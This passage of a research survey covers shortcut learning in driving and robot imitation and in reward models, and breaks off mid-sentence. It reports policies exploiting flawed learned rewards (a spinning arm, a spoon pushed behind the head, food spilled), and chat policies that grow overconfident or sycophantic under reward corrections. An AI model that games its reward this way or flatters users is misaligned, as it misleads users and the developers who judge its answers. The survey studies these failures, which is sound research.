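Driving researchers kept rewarding the shortcut for years, largely because of how they tested their systems. An *open-loop* test compares a planned route with what a human driver did in a recording, while a *closed-loop* test lets the plan change what happens next. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that a planner could match the best open-loop results using only the car's own motion, with no data about the road. In an open-loop test, the recorded car follows the human's route whatever the planner does, so the correlation between the car's motion and the driver's next action still holds.

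Closed-loop tests expose the problem only if the model has to react to its surroundings. In *Driving on Memory* (2026), a model without cameras scored 32.2% in one closed-loop simulator, close to the 36.4% scored by a model with cameras. The paper attributes the close result to the simulator involving little interaction with moving traffic. In a second simulator, the gap between models with and without cameras grew substantially when the test changed from open to closed loop.

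Some designers now restrict where information about the car's motion can go within the model. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) uses one branch to plan from the scene and another to plan from the car's motion, and reports less reliance on the shortcut. But *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (November 2026) still calls shortcut learning an open challenge for driving systems of this kind.

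### Copying too much and too little

Many robotics teams have dealt with history by leaving it out. But a robot that has to count scoops needs that history, as does an assistant that has to remember its user. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) re-examines why history hurts. The usual explanation was the *copycat problem*, in which a policy repeats its recent actions and ignores what is in front of it.

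To measure copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the one before it, once for the expert's runs and once for the policy's. They then divided the prediction error for the expert by the error for the policy. A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are easier to predict from the previous action than the expert's are.

On three simulated tasks, older regression policies, which output a single best guess, did copy more than the expert. Diffusion policies, a newer type that starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of actions, copied too little, with ratios roughly 10 to 100 times too low. They also got worse when given a long history, but the cause was their failure to carry information from past actions into later ones.

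The team's remedy, *past-token prediction*, trains the policy to output its past actions as well as its next ones, which requires it to keep track of what it has done. When the robot is running, the policy can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose past actions best match what the robot did. On four real tasks that required memory, such as moving exactly two scoops, the average success rate was 70%. Policies without history averaged 15%, and those with history but no past-token prediction scored near zero on three of the four tasks.

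This seems to contradict the 2019 experiments, where access to the previous action hurt performance. The two results are consistent if a policy should depend on the past about as much as the expert does, since the 2019 networks depended on it too much and the diffusion policies too little.

### Keeping only the moments that matter

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, think the deeper problem is that training data covers too few of the possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with their length. Human demonstrators also rarely fumble, so a robot that misses a grasp has a history unlike any in its training data.

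Their best evidence is an attempted fix that made performance worse. A simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit code, so it had to keep track of how many buttons it had pressed. The researchers trained the network's vision component to predict the true count. Its predictions improved on new expert runs, but on the policy's own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. In the bird experiments, correct labels fixed a classifier because the examples included every combination of bird and background. The robot's labels were also correct, but its examples were all expert runs, so the network could learn to predict the count from anything that accompanies it in those runs.

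BPP gives the policy the current view and a few *key frames* from moments when something relevant happened. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, picks the key frames by answering simple questions about the camera image. A missed grasp leaves no key frame, so the policy gets similar input from a clumsy run and a smooth one. The success rates below are from real robots.

| Task | Key frames | Past-token prediction | Plain history | Current view only |
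|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| Add two handfuls of marshmallows | 65.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Replace a mug | 60.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Take apart and restack a puzzle | 56.0% | 52.0% | 21.0% | 6.5% |
| Average | 53.6% | 31.8% | 12.8% | 14.4% |

With plain history, the robot sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper. Past-token prediction helped when past movements revealed how far the task had progressed, as in the puzzle. It didn't help with the drawers, because the arm pulls away the same way whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed. On the mug task, adding demonstrations made plain history worse at first, but with enough of them it performed as well as key frames.

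Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Models*, replace the key frames with a learned summary. During training, vision-language models mark the patches of past and present images that matter for the task. A network then learns to compress the whole history into a compact code from which those patches can be recovered, and the policy acts on the code. Across three simulated tasks and one real one, the average success rate was 91.5%, against 66.8% for a key-frame method. (The tasks weren't those in the table above.)

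The summary was meant to save time, since the robot no longer has to consult a large model while it works. The higher success rate surprised the team. On two of the three simulated tasks, the key-frame policy failed only in control, such as by picking the right drawer but just missing the handle. Dashora and colleagues suspect that every extra input image makes fine movements less reliable, even when the image is relevant.

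In both studies, the researchers still had to specify what was relevant by writing questions for the vision-language model for each task. A common and less demanding alternative is to sample frames at regular intervals, which requires no judgement about relevance. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, found a shortcut in this method.

Zhang and An tested a published policy that picks up a cube a set number of times and then presses a button. It normally succeeded in 47 of 50 simulated runs. When they made the robot pause twice for five seconds, it succeeded in only 16, and nearly all the failures came from pressing the button too early. In the demonstrations, elapsed time alone gives the right count in 89% of cases, so the policy had learned to treat elapsed time as a measure of progress. When they kept the pauses but hid the paused frames from the policy's memory,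 success returned almost to normal. Making the recorded time stamps run 50% fast, without any pauses, cut successes to 18, and every failure was an early press.

Deleting the time stamps and retraining didn't fix the problem, because frames from the pause still took up some of the memory's 32 places. Training with pauses didn't work either, because pauses stopped hurting performance on this task only when the policy had become worse at counting in general. Collapsing any stretch in which the world returned to an earlier state worked better, and recovered half or more of the loss without retraining. But on counting tasks this can also collapse genuine repetitions, since they too return the world to an earlier state.

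### When the person says what matters

*CIVIL*, by Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), has the human teacher judge what is relevant. In its example, a robot learns to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. If the bowl is always 10 cm to the left of the cup, then "go to the cup", "go 10 cm to the right of the bowl" and any average of the two fit every demonstration exactly. More demonstrations with the same arrangement wouldn't rule out any of them.

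The teacher sticks small markers on the objects that matter and talks during the demonstration, for example saying "pick up the cup". Software finds the marked and mentioned objects in the camera images and blacks out everything else. The policy learns from these masked images and from the markers' positions. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the robot doesn't need markers or speech after training.

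In one simulated task, the robot saw demonstrations with a red block on the left or right of a table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked the block up from the middle as well, while the other methods did so less than 20% of the time. Part of that advantage may come from CIVIL's extra training images, which included no actions but showed the block in random positions and gave its location.

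In experiments with a real robot, Dai and colleagues included misleading objects, such as a tomato can that appeared in training whenever the right action was to stir vegetables. CIVIL did best on all four tasks. A rival method that also knew which object mattered succeeded less than 15% of the time. The researchers suggest this was because it still received features from the whole image and had to locate the object again while the robot was moving.

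Explaining takes time that a teacher could spend on more demonstrations, so the team also compared teaching with and without explanations when the teaching time was equal. Ten people each had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with markers and speech and once without. They averaged about 9 demonstrations with the explanations and 11 without. The robot trained on the explained demonstrations did significantly better. Eight of the ten people had worked with robots before, which may have helped them judge what a robot needs to know.

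## Robot arms taught by comparisons: extra features and missing ones

The teachers in Dai and colleagues' experiments named the objects that mattered. Someone who compares two recordings of a robot says only which is better, not why. Tien and colleagues studied what reward models learn from such comparisons. Their 2022 experiments are useful here because the researchers both left unneeded features in the input and hid needed ones, in the same family of simulated tasks.

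### Three tasks and 52,326 comparisons

In the first task, an arm with two joints must bring its tip to a target. In the second, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in the third it scratches an itch on a person's arm. Each task has a formula, the *true reward*, that measures how well a run went. For the reaching task, the formula subtracts both the distance between the tip and the target and a penalty for the force used.

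Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then generated 324 runs of varying quality by replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. They paired every run with every other, making 52,326 comparisons, and used the true reward instead of human judgement to label the better run in each pair, so the labels had no errors. They trained a small neural network as a reward model on these comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and then trained a policy for a million steps to maximise the model's score.

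Test accuracy in the table is the share of new pairs that the reward model ranked correctly.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Scratching an itch | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the failed policy higher than the policy trained on the true reward, so the failures weren't due to a lack of training. In the reaching task, it gave the failed policy 45.0 and the other policy 3.4, but their true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6. Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*, where the reward model has a low error on test data but a policy that optimises it behaves badly.

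Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 0.057 to 0.603, but success at reaching rose only from 0.04 to 0.10, and at scratching from 0 to 0.013. The variety in the data grew less than the number of comparisons did, because the largest set had 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but came from only about eight times as many runs (324 versus 40).

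### The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head

The reaching model received 13 numbers at each step. Five affected the true reward: three for the gap between tip and target, and two for the force at the joints. The other eight were distractors, including each joint's angle and turning speed. In the training runs, high speed went with high reward slightly more often than chance, so the model gave speed a small positive weight.

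A small weight on speed does little harm while speeds stay normal. As a made-up example, suppose the score falls by 1 for each unit of distance from the target and rises by 0.05 for each unit of speed. If the target is at most 1 unit away and speeds in the recordings never exceed 2, speed adds at most 0.1 and seldom changes which run scores higher. But an arm spinning at a speed of 100 gains 5 points, far more than the 1 point it can lose by missing the target.

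The trained policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. The reward model had correctly ranked runs with a folded arm below runs that reached the target, but none of the recordings showed an arm spinning at anything like that speed. The imitators in the driving experiments drifted into unfamiliar situations through their own mistakes, whereas training on a reward model pushes a policy towards such situations because it reinforces whatever the model overrates.

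The feeding model learned the wrong rule for a causal feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Let d be the front-to-back part of this position, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward depends on distance, so it is highest when d is 0. In most of the recordings, the spoon approached from the front. If d runs from −30 cm to 0, "higher is better" ranks the positions exactly as "closer to 0 is better" does. The model learned "higher is better", which uses the signed difference instead of the distance. Its score therefore kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth, and the policy moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

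The scratching model made the same mistake about direction. It also gave too much weight to the movement of two joints, so the arm turned its last section in circles near the itch.

Tien and colleagues then removed distractor features from the input. In the reaching task, performance rose almost linearly as they removed more, and was far better once all eight were gone. The feeding task didn't benefit because its main error involved the spoon's relative position, which the model needed and which even a perfect list of relevant features would have included. Adding recordings with the spoon behind the head, or using the plain distance as an input, would probably have helped more.

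### Food the reward model couldn't see

Taking away a causal feature did great damage. When the feeding model could see the food particles, the resulting policy succeeded 0.973 of the time. When the researchers hid them, success fell to 0.040. (The first figure is well above the 0.603 in the table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, but the fall is large from either starting point.)

The comparisons still depended on where the food went, so the model had to fit them using the remaining features. It put extra weight on the spoon's position, and some on a joint angle and two of the arm's movements, which had no bearing on the true reward. The policy learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth while spilling the food.

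A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward. It couldn't see the food either, but its reward fell whenever it spilled some, so it learned movements that kept the food on the spoon. The learned reward couldn't take spills into account because the reward model couldn't see the food, and this caused the harm.

In the itch task, the problem was how the input was represented. A touch counts as a scratch only if the tool is near the itch, has moved far enough from the last point of contact, and isn't pressing too hard. The reward model received all the information needed to determine this, including the tool's previous position. Tien and colleagues tried adding comparisons, enlarging the network, and removing the distractors, but the policy still didn't learn to scratch.

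Performance rose drastically when Tien and colleagues added a single yes-or-no feature, "scratched", which was true when the robot had made a successful scratching motion. This feature contained no new information but made a causal relation easy to extract, as the overhead picture did in the driving experiments. The researchers suspect that without it, the network relies on correlations between a few variables that hold throughout a run, and so never learns a rule that combines many. Their result on another task, in which a simulated animal runs, fits this explanation. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model received directly, and the model learned roughly the right reward from 7,140 or more comparisons.

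### Noisy comparisons and reassuring test scores

Tien and colleagues also simulated four kinds of imperfect rater. One chose partly at random, especially when two runs were close in quality. Another gave less weight to the early part of each run, a third skipped pairs in which both runs were bad, and the fourth gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Performance fell sharply while test accuracy stayed high. With the partly random rater and the one who skipped bad pairs, test accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect rater. Across the experiments, some models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 produced worse behaviour than models that were trained on less data and scored 0.985.

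With a partly random rater, adding comparisons even seemed to make the policy worse, although the share of wrong labels barely changed (2.7% in the medium dataset and 2.9% in the large one). Random errors are supposed to average out, and in a sense they did, since the model still predicted the recordings well. The trouble appeared elsewhere. The researchers used a standard measure of how far a learned reward is from the true one over a given set of situations. In one version of the feeding task, they compared a model trained on noisy labels with one trained on clean labels:

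| Distance from the true reward | Noisy labels | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| In the recorded situations | 0.136 | 0.165 |
| In situations met while training the policy | 0.164 | 0.130 |

A developer who checked only the recordings would have picked the noisy model.

Tien and colleagues tried to remedy this by penalising the policy for entering situations unlike the recordings. Chat assistants get a similar penalty. They trained a second network to recognise such situations and subtracted its output from the reward, but performance got worse because the policy found ways to exploit the penalty as well. They also tried collecting new comparisons as the policy learned, using ten fresh runs in each of 50 rounds, but the policy still performed poorly.

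Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, had more success by choosing the comparisons carefully. In some of their tasks, an agent crosses a grid to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water is a good sign that it has arrived. A reward model can therefore learn to reward calm water, which an agent can produce by standing still anywhere.

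The method selects the runs whose ranking would be most informative for the model, then places each one in a full ranking from best to worst. In a version of the grid with lava, its average return was 17.7, against 8.7 for standard training. It had the highest average in five of six tasks, but the statistical evidence was weak because each task was repeated only five times. The averages depended mainly on how many of the five repetitions learned the wrong goal.

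### Asking people for the reason

Even with a well-chosen comparison, the model has to infer the reason for the answer. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, cite Tien's results and add a short reason to each comparison. In one simulated task, a robot has to pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always red in training, and the reason given is "the cube is larger".

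A language model converts the reason into a direction in the reward model's representation space. Training splits each run's representation into the part along this direction and the rest. Scores based on the first part have to account for the preference, while scores based on the rest have to be about equal for both runs. In the test, the researchers swapped the colours so that the larger cube was blue. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

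| Training data and method | Usual colours | Colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of picking only | 0.980 | 0.540 |
| Comparisons of picking and placing | 0.953 | 0.600 |
| The same, with reasons as an extra training target | 0.940 | 0.620 |
| The same, with reasons used to split the representation | 0.993 | 0.820 |

The larger cube was always blue in the placing task, so adding that task weakened the link between size and the color red, which explains a little of the gain. Every version of the model also received an instruction containing the words "the larger cube", so mentioning the right feature was not enough to make the model rely on it.

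When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, accuracy with swapped colours was still 0.783. Doubling the number of comparisons to 2,000 raised accuracy to 0.913, whereas the other methods gained little from extra data. The advantage was smaller when the model trained on four tasks, with accuracy of 0.773 with reasons and 0.707 without. A program wrote all the reasons, which were always correct, so Hwang and colleagues haven't shown how well the method works with the vague or mistaken reasons people sometimes give.

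An instruction can serve the same purpose as a reason. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) pairs demonstrations with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. During training, the method adds random noise to each of the other numbers and penalises the reward model if its score changes. The method outperformed earlier language-based methods by up to 15%, and they needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match it.

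Deleting the unmarked numbers worked well when the marks were perfect but poorly when they came from the language model. The team thinks this is probably because the language model sometimes marked a relevant number as irrelevant. Deleting that number has the same effect as hiding the food from the feeding model, whereas a penalty still lets the reward model use it if the demonstrations strongly suggest it matters. The method also worked on a real arm, using 1,200 demonstrations by two experts. The gap between the movements it chose and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier approach.

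People can also identify a feature without words. If someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop with a cup beside it, the push moves the arm away from both, so it doesn't show which one matters. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, keep the arm's path fixed and have the person move the laptop instead. Nothing else changes, so only the laptop can explain the correction. None of their models learned that the laptop mattered when given only corrections to the arm. With edits to the scene, one model learned nearly the right rule, although others penalized too wide an area. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it isn't known whether ordinary users would find this natural.

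### Which feature should the person explain?

All these methods depend on the person mentioning the right thing. People teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about the laptop. In their demonstrations, the robot then passes the laptop at many different distances, just as it would if the teachers didn't care about the laptop.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this variation to find features that a teacher may have neglected. The robot then names the feature and asks for new demonstrations. Twelve people tried this with a real arm. They also gave demonstrations without guidance and, separately, after watching the robot act on what it had learned so far. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new demonstrations raised the quality of the learned behaviour by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. Quality fell by 0.018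 without guidance and by 0.016 when people had watched the robot first.

The gain depended on how the learning algorithm treated the demonstrations. Merker and colleagues changed its behavioural model to assume that people had attended to the named feature and much less to the others. Without this change, the same demonstrations lowered quality by 0.017. When all three conditions used the changed model, they no longer differed to a statistically significant degree. Naming the feature may therefore help mainly by justifying a better assumption about what the person was attending to.

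*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), by the same three researchers, replaces the second round of demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the features people attended to, discards its conclusions about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones hardly matter. It then shows people pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features. In simulation, this improved the learned behaviour by 13.0% over standard comparisons after five questions, and by 11.3% after ten. In a study with 12 people, telling them which feature to focus on helped further, although the researchers supplied the correct feature and the robot did not have to find it.

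Answers that focus on one feature don't show how to balance it against the others. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the benefit of the instruction to focus on it therefore peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the feature.

A robot's list of features may need several kinds of repair over time. The correction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" might reveal that the robot needs to track its distance from the laptop, that the same concern applies to phones, and that a wooden bowl it has been avoiding doesn't matter. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that lets a language model add, broaden or remove features after each correction. In a simple navigation test that required all three changes, FLEX scored 0.99 out of 1. A method that only adds features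 scored 0.69, and one that starts with a long list and only removes them scored 0.83. Each of these two methods had scored 1.00 when the test required only the kind of change it makes.

In simulations with five corrections in a row, the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they picked up misleading features. Twelve people who typed their own corrections rated FLEX higher for understanding what they meant. However, the experimenters chose the preference each person had to convey, and it was always a common one, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense to extend "laptop" to "phone", and the researchers report that this fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive.

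## Reward models for chat assistants: length, confidence and flattery

A reward model for a chat assistant takes in the whole answer, including its facts, length, tone and apparent confidence. Tien's robot reward models also received features unrelated to the task, but a formula determined which ones were unrelated. Nobody has such a formula for chat answers, and length, the best-known surface trait, matters to people only on some questions.

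### How length comes to stand for quality

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) collects the published evidence on length. Raters mildly prefer longer answers. Findeis and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose between answers by a rule that favours length, and its choices matched people's on 57.1% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 57.1% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.29. A model in training can gain this small advantage on almost every prompt, since writing another paragraph is easier than finding a better answer. Answers also grow longer when a model scores them against written criteria.

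Singhal, Goyal and colleagues gave early evidence of this in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They found that raters tended to choose longer answers and that policies wrote more after training. On one set of question-answering comparisons, balancing the lengths in the training data cut the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but it also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost most of its advantage over chance. Either it had learned little besides length, or the balancing also removed something useful.

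The second explanation is plausible because length partly reflects what the user wants. Someone who asks for a packing list usually wants a complete one, and a complete list is longer. Studies that Lamparth and colleagues cite found that scores rise with length when the extra words add information, but that the rise flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Bu and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of removing length from the score. Both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer. Their own method, which lets length count when the prompt calls for it, did better. A judge preferred answers from the policy trained with this method 37% of the time and answers from the uncorrected policy 28% of the time, although the new answers were shorter.

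Length is also tied to confidence, because language models often add qualifications when they're unsure. Raters tend to mark hedging down, and they miss more factual errors in assertive text. Reward models learn to favour confidence too. In one test that Lamparth and colleagues cite, adding a higher confidence figure to an otherwise identical answer raised its score. A length penalty therefore adds a second incentive for the policy to drop its hedges.

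### What a length penalty did

Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an existing reward model, with a penalty for length:

R′ = R − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

R is the reward model's score and λ sets the size of the length penalty. At λ = 8, an answer 50 tokens longer than another must score 4 points higher to receive the same reward after the penalty. For each prompt, the policy generated four answers, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The team used λ values of 0, 4 and 8 with four random seeds each, for a total of twelve runs of 600 steps.

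They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions and on open trivia questions, where the model had to give an answer and the probability that it was right. The row on separating right from wrong shows how often a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one, with 0.5 being chance.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
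| Accuracy, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, open questions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers dropped when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. It also made the policy wrong more often on open questions and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty did neither, so the penalty caused both problems. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success.

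Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, in which a correction removes one bias from the reward and training then pushes the policy towards another trait that the reward model still overrates. Their evidence for the harm is stronger than for this explanation. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence comes from extra mistakes. They didn't measure whether the reward model's scores depended on confidence in these answers, or whether the policy refused more questions. The accuracy at λ = 8 is also uncertain (95% interval 0.29 to 0.52), and they tested only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

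The last row of the table shows *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, which assistants can also learn from users' ratings. Sycophancy didn't change significantly. The team did find a link between sycophancy and length in another dataset, where eight models had responded to people who described a personal dispute and whom Reddit users had all judged to be at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts. When the models instead gave only a verdict, siding with the person wasn't reliably linked to the length of their full response.

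By contrast, Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that a policy that learned to exploit a reward model's preference for long answers also became more sycophantic. Whether a length penalty increases or reduces flattery may therefore depend on the model and the kind of question.

### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by measuring how often it ranks a pair correctly or how strongly its scores still follow length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such measurement, or combination of measurements, can show whether a bias was removed or relocated, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

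Their proof keeps the test set, both versions of the reward model and the definition of quality the same. It changes only the model that training starts from. With the usual penalty for moving away from that model, the best possible policy has a known form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

β is the strength of the penalty. The formula includes the old probability, so the effect of training depends on which traits occur together in the starting model's answers. If the traits are normally distributed and the score is a weighted sum of them, training changes the average of each trait by its covariance with the score, divided by β.

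The following example uses the same construction with invented numbers. Answers vary in length, confidence and substance, but people care only about substance. The reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length from the sum. If β is 1, the correction subtracts each trait's covariance with length from that trait's average. Every trait has a variance of 1, so average length falls by 1 in each case, and every nonzero covariance is 0.3 or −0.3.

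| The starting model's longer answers are | Change in confidence | Change in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| equally confident, with less substance | 0 | +0.3 | Clean success |
| less confident, with less substance | +0.3 | +0.3 | Success with a side effect |
| less confident, with more substance | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| equally confident, with more substance | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

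The three traits vary independently in the test set, which is the same for every starting model. Every figure computed from it is therefore identical in all four rows, including the one showing that the score no longer depends on length. The third row resembles what happened in the Llama experiment.

A test set made of the starting model's own answers would reveal the covariances in this simple case, but standard benchmarks for reward models use answers from other sources. Real training can also lead to behaviour that the starting model almost never produced, as with the spinning robot arm.

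Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but training behaves as though β had doubled, so the policy changes less. Lamparth and colleagues therefore ask developers to report the spread of scores before and after a correction.

#### What the trained policy reveals

The same paper proves that answers from the trained policies supply the missing information. A developer trains one policy with the original reward model and one with the corrected version, then compares the true quality of their answers and the average level of every other unwanted trait. These two comparisons are enough to distinguish the four results. For a check that takes less compute, the developer can have each reward model pick the best of several answers to a prompt. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length,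 confidence and sycophancy, with two or more starting models.

This standard is hard to meet because it requires a measure of true quality. An answer key provides one for trivia questions, but no such key exists for advice on a family argument. A judge with the same bias toward confident prose as the reward model could rate the harmful result as an improvement. Even when the standard is met, it can rule out substitution only among the traits on the developer's list.

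### Published corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections on five reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked one, with and without the correction.

Huang and colleagues' 2025 correction fits a curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it. On a set of general requests, this cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But picking the best of 64 answers only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For one reward model, this correlation went from +0.065 to −0.138, so a mild preference for longer answers became a stronger preference for shorter ones.

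A judge that adjusts for length rated the corrected model's picks worse than the uncorrected model's for two of the five reward models and better for two, with differences under 2 percentage points. On maths problems, the largest change was a fall in accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9% for one reward model.

The other correction, from a team that included Fein and Lamparth, finds and removes a direction in the reward model's internal representation that distinguishes long answers from short ones. The judge preferred the corrected picks for four of the five reward models, but the correction harmed the fifth, whose corrected picks had a win rate of only 46.2%.

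Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on such corrections, and none gave the evidence needed to show a clean success. In five, answer quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the re-tests above. Another twelve reported better answers from the policy but didn't measure enough of the other traits. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on a policy's answers. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, although a length penalty is likely to change it.

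### Splitting an answer into causal and non-causal parts

Correcting for one trait doesn't stop the reward model from relying on others. Some newer methods try to separate all the relevant information from the irrelevant, without a list of traits to remove. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, CausalRM.

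CausalRM converts the list of numbers that represents an answer into two shorter ones, a "causal" list of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" list of 512. Training then combines four aims:

1. The score must predict people's choices using only the causal list.
2. A penalty limits how much information each list can carry.
3. The two lists together must allow a decoder to reconstruct the original representation.
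4. A second network learns to predict people's choices from the non-causal list, while training adjusts that list to make its predictions fail.

The fourth aim keeps useful information out of the non-causal list, but it doesn't keep length out of the causal one. If length predicts people's choices, this aim favours removing it from the non-causal list, and the need to reconstruct the original representation then favours putting it in the causal list. Of the four aims, only the limit on information works against this. Yang and colleagues prove that their approach can recover the causal part, but the proof relies on assumptions about how the data vary that ordinary comparisons may not satisfy.

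The test results are better than this objection suggests. To test the effect of flattering phrases, the team added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to preferred and rejected answers equally often, so that it no longer indicated which was better. An ordinary reward model ranked 59.2% of pairs correctly, 11.4 points fewer than when it had trained on clean data. CausalRM ranked 70.6% correctly, only 1.7 points fewer than with clean training data. Its accuracy fell to 46.0% without the limits on information but only to 67.3% without the second network, so the limits seem to account for much of its resistance to the added phrase.

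To test for length bias, the team grouped correct maths solutions by length and compared the groups' average scores. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.12 for ODIN, an earlier method designed specifically to remove length bias.

Both tests are narrower than their names suggest. One uses a fixed opening phrase, which is easier to isolate than agreement with a user's mistaken opinion, because that agreement can take any wording. In the length test, the ordinary models scored longer solutions lower, whereas reward models for chat are usually biased toward longer answers.

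Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, make a similar distinction between what the prompt asks for and traits unrelated to it, but they don't split the representation. They train a decoder to recover the prompt from an answer. The decoder learns from four different answers to each prompt, on the theory that the content they share responds to the request, while padding and flattery vary. They then use the decoder's error to adjust how strongly the reward model learns from each comparison.

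The decoder gave the original answer a lower error than a padded or flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It did no better than chance at telling answers people had preferred from those they had rejected, so it can only supplement human judgements. Given longer and shorter versions of the same answers, an ordinary reward model split about 75 to 25, while the team's model split almost evenly. The team's model also favoured the on-topic answer 64.2% of the time when the alternative drifted off topic, against 50.0% for the ordinary model.

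#### Do these tests meet the standard?

All the robustness results above come from fixed test sets, which Lamparth and colleagues proved can't rule out substitution. Both teams also looked at the answers their reward models led to, which partly addresses this problem.

Yang and colleagues trained policies using CausalRM. On maths problems like those in training, the policy got 74.0% right, against 67.8% for one trained with an ordinary reward model. In dialogue, a language model judge preferred the CausalRM policy's answers 54.8% of the time and the ordinary policy's 12.1%, with ties in the rest. The maths result is good evidence of improvement because those problems have an answer key. But the team doesn't report changes in length, confidence or flattery for these policies, so the results don't rule out side effects of that kind.

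Lu and colleagues had their reward model pick the best of eight answers. The win rate, adjusted for length, rose from 48.31% to 49.94%, and the average answer shrank from 1,667 characters to 1,611. These results cover quality and only one trait, length, which the method was meant to correct. They acknowledge that their method may reward answers that are on topic but false. Confidence would be the most useful trait to measure next, since a confident wrong answer can reveal the prompt just as well as a careful right one.

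For maths, Yang and colleagues could fill much of the gap by measuring the length and stated confidence of answers their policies have already generated. Dialogue would be harder because a language model scores the quality of the answers, and such models often give longer answers higher scores too.

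## A student who puts off work: what a full record of behaviour leaves open

Reward models for chat assistants learn from people's judgements of finished answers, but most human behaviour comes without such judgements. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is a method for inferring what people want from their actions alone. It searches for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it.

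One standard way to do this is Bayesian. For each candidate reward R,

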